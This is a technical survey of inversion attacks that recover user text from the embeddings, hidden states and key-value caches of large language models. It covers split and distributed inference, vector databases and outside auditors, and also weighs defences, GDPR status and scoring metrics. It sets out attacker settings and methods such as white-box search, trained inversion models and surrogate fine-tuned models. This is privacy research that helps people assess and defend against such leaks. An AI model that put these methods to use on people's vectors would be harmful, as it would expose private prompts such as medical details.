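# Recovering text from the embeddings and hidden states of large language models, and defences against it

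## How a language model turns text into vectors

A large language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, so it must first convert any text into vectors. Recovering the text from those vectors is called inversion. Researchers began studying it because some systems send or store the vectors in place of the text. For example, a phone may run the first layers of a model and pass the resulting vectors to a server, or a hospital may give a contractor vectors computed from patients' descriptions of their symptoms instead of the descriptions themselves. People who build such systems often assume that the vectors don't reveal the text. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, were among the first to test that assumption on text, and they concluded that invertible vectors need the same care as the original text.

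How much text an outsider could recover depends on which vectors they have. The sentence "Anna has asthma" can illustrate where each kind of vector comes from.

### From words to hidden states

Most language models are decoder-only transformers, networks that take a text and output the probability that each entry in a fixed vocabulary comes next. One example is Llama2-7B, which Meta released in 2023. Its dimensions are public, and *Information Leakage from Embedding in Large Language Models* (Wan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports inversion experiments on it.

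A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads. Llama 2's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which builds the vocabulary by repeatedly merging pairs of symbols that often occur side by side, so common words get their own token and rarer ones are split into pieces. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a tokenizer that splits every number into single digits, so the 250 in "250 milligrams" becomes three separate digits. "Anna has asthma" might become four tokens: "Anna", "has", "ast" and "hma". Each token has a number in the vocabulary, and the tokenizer can turn these numbers back into the sentence, so anyone who recovers the right tokens in the right order can recover the text.

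The model then looks up each token in its embedding table, a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. The token's row is its input embedding. In Llama2-7B every row has $d = 4{,}096$ numbers, so the sentence is now a matrix of $T = 4$ rows and 4,096 columns. Anyone who has the table can recover the tokens from these vectors by finding the row that matches each one exactly.

After the lookup the vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama2-7B. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the work of layer $l$ at position $t$ as two additions. In slightly simpler notation, and without the rescaling of the inputs that comes before each step:

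$$m_t = h_t^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad h_t^{(l)} = m_t + \mathrm{FFN}^{(l)}(m_t)$$

The vector $h_t^{(l)}$ is a hidden state: the vector a model holds for one token position after a given layer.

The first addition is attention, which brings in information from other positions. The layer multiplies the vector at position $t$ by a learned matrix to get a query $q_t$, and it multiplies the vector at every position $j$ up to $t$ by two more matrices to get a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. It then weights each position by how well its key matches the query,

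$$a_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and adds up the values in those proportions. (A last matrix brings the sum back to width $d$, and several such "heads", 32 in Llama2-7B, run side by side.) The second addition comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each position by itself: one matrix converts the vector to a different width, a non-linear function acts on every entry, and another matrix brings the result back to $d$ numbers.

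Because $j$ never exceeds $t$, information moves only from left to right. At every layer, the hidden state at "has" can depend only on "Anna" and "has", while the one at "hma" can depend on the whole sentence.

Each layer produces a matrix of $T$ rows and $d$ columns. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes the full set of these matrices for Llama2-7B as an array of shape $T \times L \times d$, with $L = 32$ layers. The fifteen-character example sentence produces a little over half a million numbers.

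Only the last layer's states go on to produce a prediction. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write that step as

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(h_t^{(L)})\big)$$

Here LN rescales the vector, $W_U$ is a matrix that again has one row per vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the resulting 32,000 scores into probabilities that sum to one. The final state at "hma" gives the probabilities for the token after "asthma".

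A vector that starts as the identity of its own token ends up as a prediction of the next one. The equations do not settle whether the original token's identity is still in the vector by then, so it takes experiments to find out. Layers add to the vector and do not replace it. Lombardo and colleagues also found, in eight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, that the additions are nearly perpendicular to the vector, which would tend to preserve its existing content. But in the same measurements they found a long middle stretch, on average 59% of the layers, in which updates override directions already in use, and nobody can separate a sum of 64 updates into its parts by inspection. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) report in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that researchers traditionally assumed deep states were irreversible.

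A model that writes its answer token by token stores the keys and values of all earlier positions at every layer in a key-value cache, so that it does not have to compute them again. Each entry is a hidden state multiplied by a learned matrix (*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, 2026), so the cache holds another set of vectors for every token of the prompt. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) treats this one-to-one match with the tokens as the reason a cache can expose a prompt. A simple method can recover many of the tokens. In *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026), a linear map from one layer's cached vectors to input embeddings, followed by a search for the nearest vocabulary entry, typically identified 50% to 80% of tokens, and at least 20% at the worst layer.

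### One vector for a passage, or one for every token

Search engines and document databases usually want a single vector per passage, so that they can compare passages by comparing vectors. Pooling is the step that reduces $T$ hidden states to one such vector, the text embedding. Song and Raghunathan give the two common recipes, the average of all the states and the last state alone:

$$\Phi_{\text{mean}}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t, \qquad \Phi_{\text{last}}(x) = h_T$$

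The survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025) lists using the last token's vector as the most common method for decoder-only models, because only the final position draws on the whole text. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) analyses a drawback of this method. Information about an early token can reach the embedding only through that token's influence on the final position, and this influence can fade quickly with depth. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens avoids this bottleneck but blends them together, without marking which part came from which token.

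| Object | Shape | "Anna has asthma" in Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $T$ | 4 whole numbers |
| Input embeddings | $T \times d$ | 16,384 numbers |
| Hidden states after one layer | $T \times d$ | 16,384 numbers |
| Hidden states after every layer | $T \times L \times d$ | 524,288 numbers |
| Text embedding | $d$ | 4,096 numbers |
| Next-token probabilities at one position | vocabulary size | 32,000 numbers |

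A text embedding from this model has 4,096 numbers, however long the text is. One layer's hidden states have a row of 4,096 numbers for each token, in order, so the number of rows reveals the text's length in tokens. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) points out that row $t$ depends only on the tokens up to $t$, so an attacker can recover the first token, use it to recover the second, and so on.

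To match a pooled vector by brute force, an attacker would have to try up to $32{,}000^4$ sequences of four tokens, about $10^{18}$. With the hidden states and the model's weights, an attacker can work row by row and needs at most $4 \times 32{,}000 = 128{,}000$ trials, provided that different tokens produce different states. The number of trials grows exponentially with the length of the text for the pooled vector, but only linearly for the hidden states. Real attacks on either target are much more efficient than these searches.

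Dong and colleagues argue that recovering text from hidden states is, in one respect, harder than recovering it from text embeddings. Developers train text embeddings so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors, so the vectors stay closely related to what the text is about. A hidden state only has to be useful to the next layer, and hidden states in deep layers contain abstractions that don't correspond closely to the words.

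### What counts as inversion

Let $F$ be everything a model does to a text $x$ before the resulting vectors leave the owner's control. Inversion means using $v = F(x)$ to produce a text $\hat{x}$ that is identical or close to $x$. An attacker can search for a text whose vectors match $v$, or train an inversion model, a second network that learns from pairs of vectors and texts to map vectors directly to text. Both methods require that $v$ distinguish $x$ from other texts and that finding $x$ be computationally feasible. A 2025 theorem establishes the first requirement for the hidden states of decoder-only models under some conditions.

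Attribute inference aims to recover a fact about the text, such as who wrote it. Song and Raghunathan trained a classifier on embeddings of 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author, and it matched new sentences to their authors, out of hundreds, 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier methods. Dong and colleagues call inversion, which recovers the text itself, the harder task. It is also more useful to an attacker, who can then analyse the text in any way. A defence that prevents inversion may still let an attacker infer who wrote the text.

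Gradient attacks recover training data. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model and exchange gradients, the adjustments to the model's weights computed from each party's data. Researchers have reconstructed training examples from these gradients, so the victim is the owner of the training data. Inversion, in the sense used here, recovers text that a user submits to a model from the vectors of the forward pass. Słowikowski and Majewski make the same distinction.

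Recovering a prompt from output probabilities is a more closely related problem. Wan and colleagues cite a method that reconstructs an unknown prompt from only the model's next-token distribution, and Dong and colleagues cite another that uses only the model's outputs. In both cases the attacker sees no internal vector. However, anyone who has $W_U$ and the complete list of scores can generally solve for the rescaled final hidden state, because the scores are $W_U$ times that state, which gives 32,000 equations in 4,096 unknowns.

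### The first attacks

Pan, Zhang and colleagues tested sentence embeddings from eight models, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, in *Privacy Risks of General-Purpose Language Models* (2020). A standard text decoder had recovered hardly anything useful from such embeddings, so they asked narrower questions. Their attacker collects outside text, obtains the model's embeddings of it, and trains a classifier to answer one yes-or-no question about an unseen text, such as whether it names a particular part of the body. On medical descriptions embedded by BERT, the classifier was right 99.8% of the time, averaged over ten such words, when the attacker had sample text of the same kind. Without such text, it was right 74.8% of the time.

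Pan and colleagues recovered more from text in a fixed format. They recovered the full birth date from Transformer-XL's embeddings of 18-character identity numbers at the first guess in 48.8% of cases, compared with 0.01% by chance. For RoBERTa, which uses a different tokenizer, the figure was 6.1%.

Song and Raghunathan tried to recover the words in a sentence from its embedding, but not their order. They used 100,000 sentences from books and scored recovery by F1, which combines the share of guessed words that are right with the share of original words found. In one attack, the attacker could only request embeddings and trained a network on other text to predict the set of words. This attack reached an F1 of 74 out of 100 on ALBERT, a model related to BERT. Training the network on Wikipedia instead of books lowered the score only to 72, so the attacker did not need text much like the victim's.

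With full access to the weights, Song and Raghunathan first searched directly for words whose BERT embedding matched the target. This failed almost completely, with an F1 below 1 out of 100. They then fitted a linear map from the top-layer embedding to the average of the input word vectors, searched there instead, and got an F1 of about 50. The top-layer embedding therefore contained information that the direct search had failed to recover. Wan and colleagues later based their main attack on the same method, with a transformer in place of the linear map.

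These studies also introduced defences. Song and Raghunathan trained their embedding model against a simulated attacker, which reduced inversion by about 30%. Pan and colleagues tried rounding the embedding values, adding noise, training adversarially, and projecting out sensitive directions.

Song and Raghunathan left word order as an open problem, which others had largely solved for single text embeddings by 2023. Słowikowski and Majewski describe two approaches: one group trained a decoder to generate coherent text from a pooled vector, while the vec2text method repeatedly refined a guess until its embedding was close to the target. In 2024, Wan and colleagues turned to the hidden states of Llama2-7B and ChatGLM-6B. A year later, Dong and colleagues attacked models of up to 70 billion parameters. With access to the weights, they recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer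 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a token-level F1 of 86.88.

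## When a provider or third party sees vectors instead of text

An ordinary chat service receives the user's text and converts it into tokens and hidden states on the provider's computers, so nobody there needs inversion to read it. Inversion gives outsiders new information only when they receive the vectors without the text, which doesn't happen in most current use of language models. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) compares five ways of running a model on someone else's hardware and lists only the unprotected cloud service as standard practice.

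### A model split between user and server

In split inference, the user's device runs a model's first layers and a server runs the rest. The last layer on the user's side is called the cut layer. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version. The device looks up the input embeddings, applies a small fraction of the layers and sends the hidden states to the server, one vector per token. The server applies the remaining layers, computes a score for every vocabulary entry and picks the next token. A vendor might want this because a phone cannot run the whole model, users would rather not send their text, and the vendor can keep most of the weights to itself.

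The vendor supplied the early layers to the user and still has their weights, so it can reproduce everything the device does, which is the most useful capability an attacker could have. It also sees the answer as plain text, because its own server picks the output tokens, and an answer about inhaler doses reveals much of the question. Fan and colleagues therefore study only the privacy of the prompt.

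Cunningham built a version that also keeps the answer's tokens on the user's side. It splits the 32 layers of Mistral 7B between two machines. A local graphics card holds the embedding table, the first two layers, the last two layers and the final step that produces tokens, while a rented cloud machine runs the 28 layers in between. Each token crosses the network as 4,096 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes, roughly two thousand times the size of its text. Each token of the answer is still exposed twice in vector form. The cloud machine returns a late hidden state that nearly determines the next token, and the user's card then sends back an early hidden state computed from that token. Cunningham notes that both crossings are only two layers away from the text.

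This prototype ran over the public internet and produced about nine tokens a second on a connection with an 80-millisecond delay. The same local card could run the whole model at about 39 tokens a second, so splitting only makes sense for models too large for the user's hardware. Cunningham rates the approach as deployable today, which seems fair, although the rating applies to a working prototype rather than a service with customers.

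Some designs run part of the split model inside secure hardware, which shields the computation from the machine's owner. Dong and colleagues point out that whoever runs the remaining layers still receives hidden states.

### Layers shared among several servers

A very large model may not fit on any one participant's machine. Petals lets many people each host a few layers and pass the hidden states along. Cunningham compares it to the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and reports that it ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on consumer graphics cards at about one step per second. EdgeShard divides a model among edge devices and cloud machines, and Helix divides one among different kinds of graphics cards in different regions. According to Cunningham, such systems are designed for speed and efficient use of hardware, and privacy is not a main goal.

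Distributed inference exposes the same vectors as split inference, but to more parties. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, describe how someone could exploit Petals, where a participant may host a client, a server or both. An attacker who hosts a server starting at layer $m$ receives the output of layer $m-1$ for every prompt that other people route through it. The attacker can also submit their own text through the client and record the vectors that arrive at their server. This gives them matched pairs of text and vectors, which are enough to train an inversion model. Luo and colleagues add that the developers of such systems acknowledge a possible privacy risk but have not established how large it is.

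Luo and colleagues assume that this attacker knows only the parts of the model it hosts. Dong and colleagues assume that an attacker in the same system, Petals, can access all the weights, because a server has to choose which layers to host as the load changes. BLOOM's weights are also public. Dong and colleagues' assumption is therefore more realistic for Petals, and attacks that don't need the weights give a lower bound on what a participant could do.

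If one company owns all the devices in EdgeShard, the hidden states never reach an outsider, so the privacy risk depends more on the number of owners than on the number of machines.

### Fine-tuning

Wan and colleagues define their setting as split inference, where the user runs the first part of the model and the provider runs the second. They motivate their attack partly by federated fine-tuning, but there the parties usually exchange only gradients or weight updates, not hidden states, so the relevant threat is a gradient attack.

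In split fine-tuning, hidden states do leave the data owner. The owner runs the first layers on each training example and sends the result to a server, which runs the rest and returns gradients so that the owner can update its layers. The server's operator could try to invert the states as they arrive. It could also send back gradients designed to make later states easier to invert, and Fan and colleagues cite earlier work on split learning that reconstructed data in this way. Luo and colleagues point out that those earlier attacks mostly targeted images and typically required the attacker to train a stand-in for the layers they could not see, which would be very expensive for a large language model. If the owner is adapting a public model, however, the attacker can download a good stand-in. Wan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had started to explore federated fine-tuning of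 language models, so both forms are best treated as research proposals.

### Embedding services, vector databases and caches

Commercial vector databases store text embeddings so that a program can find relevant passages and insert them into a language model's prompt. A company that sells embeddings receives the text, because it has to compute the vectors from it. A separate company that hosts the database may receive only the vectors, which is the case Wan and colleagues have in mind.

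The host often has the text as well, because the program uses the passage itself and the simplest place to store it is beside its vector. Inversion becomes relevant when the owner keeps the passages elsewhere and gives the host only vectors and reference numbers, or when a thief copies only the vectors. If the host or thief knows which embedding service the owner used, they can usually buy embeddings of their own text from it.

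Language models normally keep a key-value cache while they run. In a chat service, the provider holding the cache has already received the prompt, so it learns nothing new from the cache. In split inference, the cache does add to the exposure. Cunningham's cloud machine keeps the keys and values for its 28 layers throughout a session and discards them after five minutes without activity, but a curious operator could save a copy.

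Some systems also pass caches between machines, processing prompts on one group and generating answers on another. Cunningham cites a proposal for doing this over long-distance networks. If one company owns both groups, no new party sees the cache, but the cache could still leak, or the company could delete a user's prompt and overlook the cache. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) list leaked caches, shared inference and any service that lets customers request hidden states as natural settings for their inversion method.

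### Outside safety auditors

Researchers have found that hidden states can reveal when a model is stating something false or responding to an attempt to bypass its safety training. A company could therefore hire an outside auditor to monitor the hidden states without showing the auditor any prompts. Dong and colleagues consider an auditor who has permission to read the states, quietly stores them and inverts them later.

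This setting is the most speculative of the group. Detectors that read hidden states exist mainly as research, and Dong and colleagues' commercial example is a safety classifier that OpenAI might run on its own service. A company that monitors its own model already has the prompts. The scenario is still worth planning for, because an auditor needs stored examples from particular layers to build a detector and would need the same examples to train an inversion model.

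### What the attacker knows and may do

Nearly all of this work assumes an honest-but-curious attacker, one who follows the protocol but tries to learn the text from what they receive. Such a server operator runs its layers correctly and returns the right results but keeps a copy of the vectors, which the user cannot detect. The assumption rules out any interference. Fan and colleagues' attacker may not alter the output tokens, and Dong and colleagues' attacker may not interact with the victim. An attacker who submits their own text as an ordinary user still counts as passive.

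Real operators could do more than the passive assumption allows. Cunningham mentions a malicious provider that returns corrupted vectors or identifies requests from their timing, but leaves defences against it out of scope. A dishonest provider could therefore achieve at least as much as attacks that succeed under the passive assumption.

Passive attackers still differ widely in what they know. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, while one with black-box access can only observe or request vectors. Surrogate data is text the attacker owns and uses in place of the victim's to train an inversion model.

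| Attacker | Weights | Cut layer | Can request vectors for own text | Surrogate data | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-inference provider (Fan and colleagues) | All | Known | No need, can compute them | None needed | Passive |
| Server in a shared model (Dong and colleagues) | All | Known | No need, can compute them | None needed | Passive |
| Outside auditor (Dong and colleagues) | None | Known | Yes | Similar to the victim's | Passive |
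| Participant in a shared model (Luo and colleagues) | Only the parts they host | Any | Yes, without limit or up to a budget | Same kind as the victim's, another kind, or none | Passive |
| Cloud provider (Cunningham) | The middle 28 of 32 layers | Known | Test used about 880 matched pairs | Mixed general, medical, legal and code text | Passive |
| Holder of leaked states (Nikolaou and colleagues) | All | Known | No need, can compute them | None needed | Not specified |

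Whether the attacker has the model's weights makes the largest difference. An attacker who has them can compute the vectors for any guess and compare the result with what the victim sent, without training on similar text or contacting anyone. Otherwise, the attacker needs matched pairs of text and vectors, which are easiest to get by becoming a user.

Needing to know the cut layer is a smaller obstacle for an attacker. Cunningham suggests changing the cut at random for each request, so an attacker would need a separate inversion model for every possible cut. This makes an attack harder but can't hide the cut from the server's operator, because each request has to specify which layer the server runs next.

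### Why the weights are so often available

Cunningham's privacy analysis assumes that the cloud provider lacks the embedding table and the four local layers. This assumption fails for the published model, as Cunningham acknowledges, because Mistral 7B is free to download. Cunningham proposes that each organisation fine-tune its local layers and keep them secret. That might not be enough, because a small network in Cunningham's own test recovered more than half the tokens without using any of the missing weights. The network needed matched pairs of text and vectors from the system, but a provider that can't become a user might still obtain some by guessing text, such as a fixed instruction at the start of every request.

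Fine-tuning also gives less protection than it appears to. Most organisations start from a public model because training a large one from scratch is so expensive, and Dong and colleagues' black-box attack relies on this. Their attacker first checks whether the target derives from a model they know. If it does, they train a surrogate for the victim's model and run the white-box attack on that. This can work because fine-tuning starts from the public weights and often changes them only slightly, so the public model's hidden states remain a fair approximation of the private model's. Cunningham proposes altering the model with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and needs little compute, but suspects that random changes of this sort would not stop an attacker who retrains on the altered vectors. Nobody has tested this on Cunningham's system.

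Some cases are still truly black-box, such as an auditor reading the states of a company's unpublished model or a database host holding vectors from a proprietary embedding service. But in split inference with an open-weight model, a user should assume that the provider has all the weights.

### Whether the vectors are personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. "Anna has asthma" qualifies if the holder can tell which Anna it refers to. It is less clear whether the sentence still qualifies when it is stored as a vector of 16,384 numbers, and the best-known regulatory paper on language models is about something other than such vectors.

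In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection concludes that a stored model contains no personal data. The Commissioner reasons that training breaks text into tokens and turns it into abstract patterns, which no longer refer to particular people. The Commissioner adds that the GDPR does apply to the inputs and outputs of a system built around the model. In a footnote, the Commissioner rejects the comparison between a model and an encrypted file, because encryption preserves a text in full and the right key restores it, while no key restores a model's training data.

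Nikolaou and colleagues reply that this analysis covers training data and weights, not the hidden states a model computes from a user's prompt. They proved that, under some conditions, different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states in a decoder-only model, and they recovered prompts exactly from those states. They conclude that a company that stores or transmits hidden states is handling the user's verbatim text and should have the same obligations as if it held the prompt. The Hamburg footnote supports their case, because under its test a prompt's hidden states look much like an encrypted file. The key is the model's weights, which anyone can download if the model is open-weight.

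Under EU law, whether vectors are personal data depends on who holds them as well as on whether text can be recovered from them. The leading case is EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without the information linking them to people. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for every holder, and may not be personal for a recipient who can't identify the people concerned. But the agency still had a duty to inform people about recipients, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone, because the court judged that duty from the agency's position when it collected the comments.

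The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend the GDPR's definition of personal data in light of this ruling. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reports that a leaked member-state draft from February 2026 removed the amendment. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that a compromise text from May also left it out. The court's approach doesn't depend on the amendment, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, has adopted it in draft guidance. The Board accepted comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

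In *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the EDPB judges data that a company processes on another organisation's behalf from the position of the organisation that gives the instructions. This rule would decide many business cases regardless of whether the vectors can be inverted. Suppose a hospital hires a cloud provider to run the later layers of a model on messages from patients. The hospital knows whose messages they are, so on this reasoning the hidden states are personal data for both the hospital and the provider, even if the provider could never read the messages.

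When the recipient acts independently, as a stranger hosting a Petals server might, it matters whether they could identify someone by means "reasonably likely to be used". The Board reads this broadly. Information can relate to a person even if it takes further processing to reveal the link, and a recipient who lacks the skill to identify people may still have the means if they could easily hire someone who has it. Under that reading, hidden states from an open-weight model would probably be personal data for the Petals host whenever the underlying text identifies someone. If the text identifies nobody, the host's ability to recover it would not make it personal data.

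A database host with vectors from a secret embedding model has a better argument that the data is anonymous, but that argument may not last, because the EDPB expects identification to become easier as techniques improve. It recommends that holders reassess their data periodically. The host also could not rely mainly on a contract that forbids inversion. The EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal prohibition, and accepts it only as a supplement to technical protection.

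## How to measure what an inversion recovers

Inversion attacks often recover only part of a text, so any claim about how much an attacker could read depends on how researchers score partial recoveries. Suppose a clinic sends out vectors computed from "patient Maria Lopez takes 50 mg sertraline", and an attacker recovers "patient Maria Gomez takes 20 mg sertraline". Five of the seven words match, and 71.4% sounds like a serious leak even though the surname and the dose are wrong. Those are among the details the clinic most needs to protect.

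### Counting matching words

Token accuracy is the share of positions where the recovered token equals the original one. If we count words instead of tokens to keep the arithmetic simple, the example scores 5/7. This measure suits hidden states, which reveal how many tokens the text has. It is much less suitable for attacks that generate free text, because one extra word at the start shifts every later word out of position.

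Precision and recall ignore position. If the two texts have $m$ tokens in common, and the original has $T$ tokens and the recovery $\hat{T}$, then

$$P = \frac{m}{\hat{T}}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{T}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision is the share of guessed words that are correct, recall is the share of the original words that the attack finds, and F1 is high only if both are high. An attack that makes a few safe guesses can have high precision and recover very little. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from embeddings of Wikipedia sentences, where a word classifier was right in 85% of its guesses but found only 11% of the words.

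ROUGE-1 counts overlapping single words in the same way, so its F1 version also gives 71.4%. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In the example, that list is "patient Maria takes mg sertraline", again five words out of seven.

BLEU comes from machine translation and rewards unbroken runs of correct words. For each run length $n$ from one to four, $p_n$ is the share of the recovery's runs that also occur in the original, and

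$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP} \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

where BP is a penalty for recoveries shorter than the original. The example has $p_1 = 5/7$ and $p_2 = 2/6$, but no run of three words survives the two errors, so its BLEU is zero. Researchers usually avoid such zeros by adding up the counts over the whole test set before multiplying. BLEU is still unreliable for very short texts, and Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, left it out when they tried to recover passwords.

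Exact match is the share of texts that an attack recovers in full. Studies need to state their matching rule, because some ignore differences in capital letters and spaces. Ignoring these differences is harmless for most prose but not for passwords.

The table scores the example and three other possible recoveries of the same sentence, in percent.

| Recovered text | Token accuracy | F1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Exact match | Name and dose right? |
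|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| patient Maria Gomez takes 20 mg sertraline | 71.4 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 0 | 0 | No |
| client Maria Lopez takes 50 mg Zoloft | 71.4 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 61.5 | 0 | Yes |
| 50 mg sertraline takes patient Maria Lopez | 14.3 | 100 | 42.9 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| the patient Maria Lopez takes 50 mg sertraline | 0 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 84.1 | 0 | Yes |

Zoloft is a brand name for sertraline, so the "client" recovery reveals everything in the sentence, yet it has the same F1 as the recovery with the wrong surname and dose. The reordered recovery has an F1 of 100% because it contains all the correct words, but its ROUGE-L is only 42.9% because the longest sequence still in the original order, such as "patient Maria Lopez", is three words. The lost order hardly matters to someone reading about Maria's prescription, but it would matter a great deal if the text were "Lopez sued Gomez", since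 "Gomez sued Lopez" reverses the meaning and still has an F1 of 100%.

Counting tokens instead of words can make wrong numbers look partly right. Llama 2 makes each digit a separate token, so an inversion that recovers 20 instead of 50 gets credit for the zero.

Exact match has the opposite weakness, because it counts a text with one missing "the" as a complete failure. The problem gets worse as texts get longer. If an attack recovers each token correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, it recovers all $T$ tokens with probability $p^T$. At $p = 0.99$ that is 90% for 10 tokens, 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000 tokens. Exact match can therefore be near zero for long documents even when an attacker could easily read the recovered text. Słowikowski and Majewski found that their attack's errors were mostly on common function words, while it recovered content words almost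 perfectly.

It is best to report exact match and F1 together, because an average F1 does not show how the recovered words are distributed across texts. Seputis and colleagues tried two inversion models on embeddings of 1,000 easy passwords. The models had almost the same F1, 37% and 36%, but the first recovered no password in full, while the second recovered 36% of them. Nearly all of the second model's F1 must have come from complete recoveries, the only kind that lets someone log in directly.

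### Comparing meaning

BERTScore gives credit for different words with similar meanings. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, run both texts through a language model to get a vector for each token, and then match each token to the most similar one in the other text. If $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$ are the original's and the recovery's vectors, scaled to length one, then

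$$R_{\mathrm{BERT}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i} \max_j \mathbf{x}_i \cdot \hat{\mathbf{x}}_j, \qquad P_{\mathrm{BERT}} = \frac{1}{\hat{T}}\sum_{j} \max_i \mathbf{x}_i \cdot \hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$$

and the two combine into an F1 as before. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU prefers "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars", which is the mistake that BERTScore is meant to correct.

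BERTScore is a poor measure of whether private details leaked, because names and numbers of the same type tend to have similar vectors, so a wrong one lowers the score only slightly. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), replacing "seven" coworkers with "eight" changed the score by 0.28%. *FinNuE* (2025) reports that the score stays high even when a 4% rise in revenue becomes 40%, partly because the tokens for the two numbers share a digit.

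Raw BERTScores also make matches look closer than they are. Zhang and colleagues found that the scores fall in a narrow range, and suggest rescaling them so that random pairs of sentences average zero. An example in PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score* has a raw F1 of 0.959 and a rescaled F1 of 0.759, which implies that unrelated English sentences score about 0.83 on average with that model. A raw score of 0.87 would therefore be about a quarter of the way from an unrelated sentence to a perfect match.

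Sentence-BERT similarity compares one vector per text. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, trained a model to produce sentence vectors whose cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) reflects similarity of meaning. The measure works reasonably well for judging whether an attacker got the gist. Their base model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 with human similarity ratings on a standard benchmark, without any training on such ratings. But the vector is by default an average over all the tokens, so a single wrong surname in a long passage may barely change it.

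Some studies use the victim's own embedding model to compute the cosine similarity between the recovered and original texts. This is a weak test for attacks such as vec2text, which search for text that scores high on that same measure. When Seputis and colleagues reran vec2text on passages of about 81 tokens, the texts recovered at its strongest setting had a similarity of 0.99 to the originals, but only 8.1% were exact matches.

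A language model can also judge whether an inversion leaks information. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) uses GPT-4o to classify, yes or no, whether a reconstructed email leaks any information about the original. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) uses a similar measure called "leakage percentage". This method can detect a leaked fact that measures of word overlap miss, but the question is so broad that revealing only that an email concerns a meeting could count as much as revealing its whole contents.

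The most direct solution is to score names, numbers and other sensitive details separately. When Tragoudaras and colleagues did this for named entities, such as people and places, the ranking of two attacks on the same Wikipedia embeddings reversed. An attack that predicts an unordered set of words had a higher F1 than one that generates sentences (35.7% against 32.4%), but it recovered only 2.4% of the named entities, while the sentence generator recovered 12.5%.

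### Separating leakage from good guessing

An inversion model learns what texts usually look like as well as how to read vectors, so it can get some words right without any information from the vector. Suppose the attacker's model receives the vector of a different prescription and produces "patient John Smith takes 20 mg fluoxetine". This output still matches three of the seven words in Maria's record (42.9%). Of the five words that the original attack got right, only "Maria" and "sertraline" are evidence that her vector leaked anything.

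Researchers can measure this effect by running the inversion model with no vector, or by shuffling the vectors so that each text gets another text's vector. Shuffling is usually the fairer control, because a network that always received a vector in training may produce nonsense without one, which would make the real attack look better than it is. Researchers can also train a separate model to guess the text without vectors. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to systems that describe a model's internal vectors in words. If such a system does well on a test without the vectors, the test isn't measuring what they contain.

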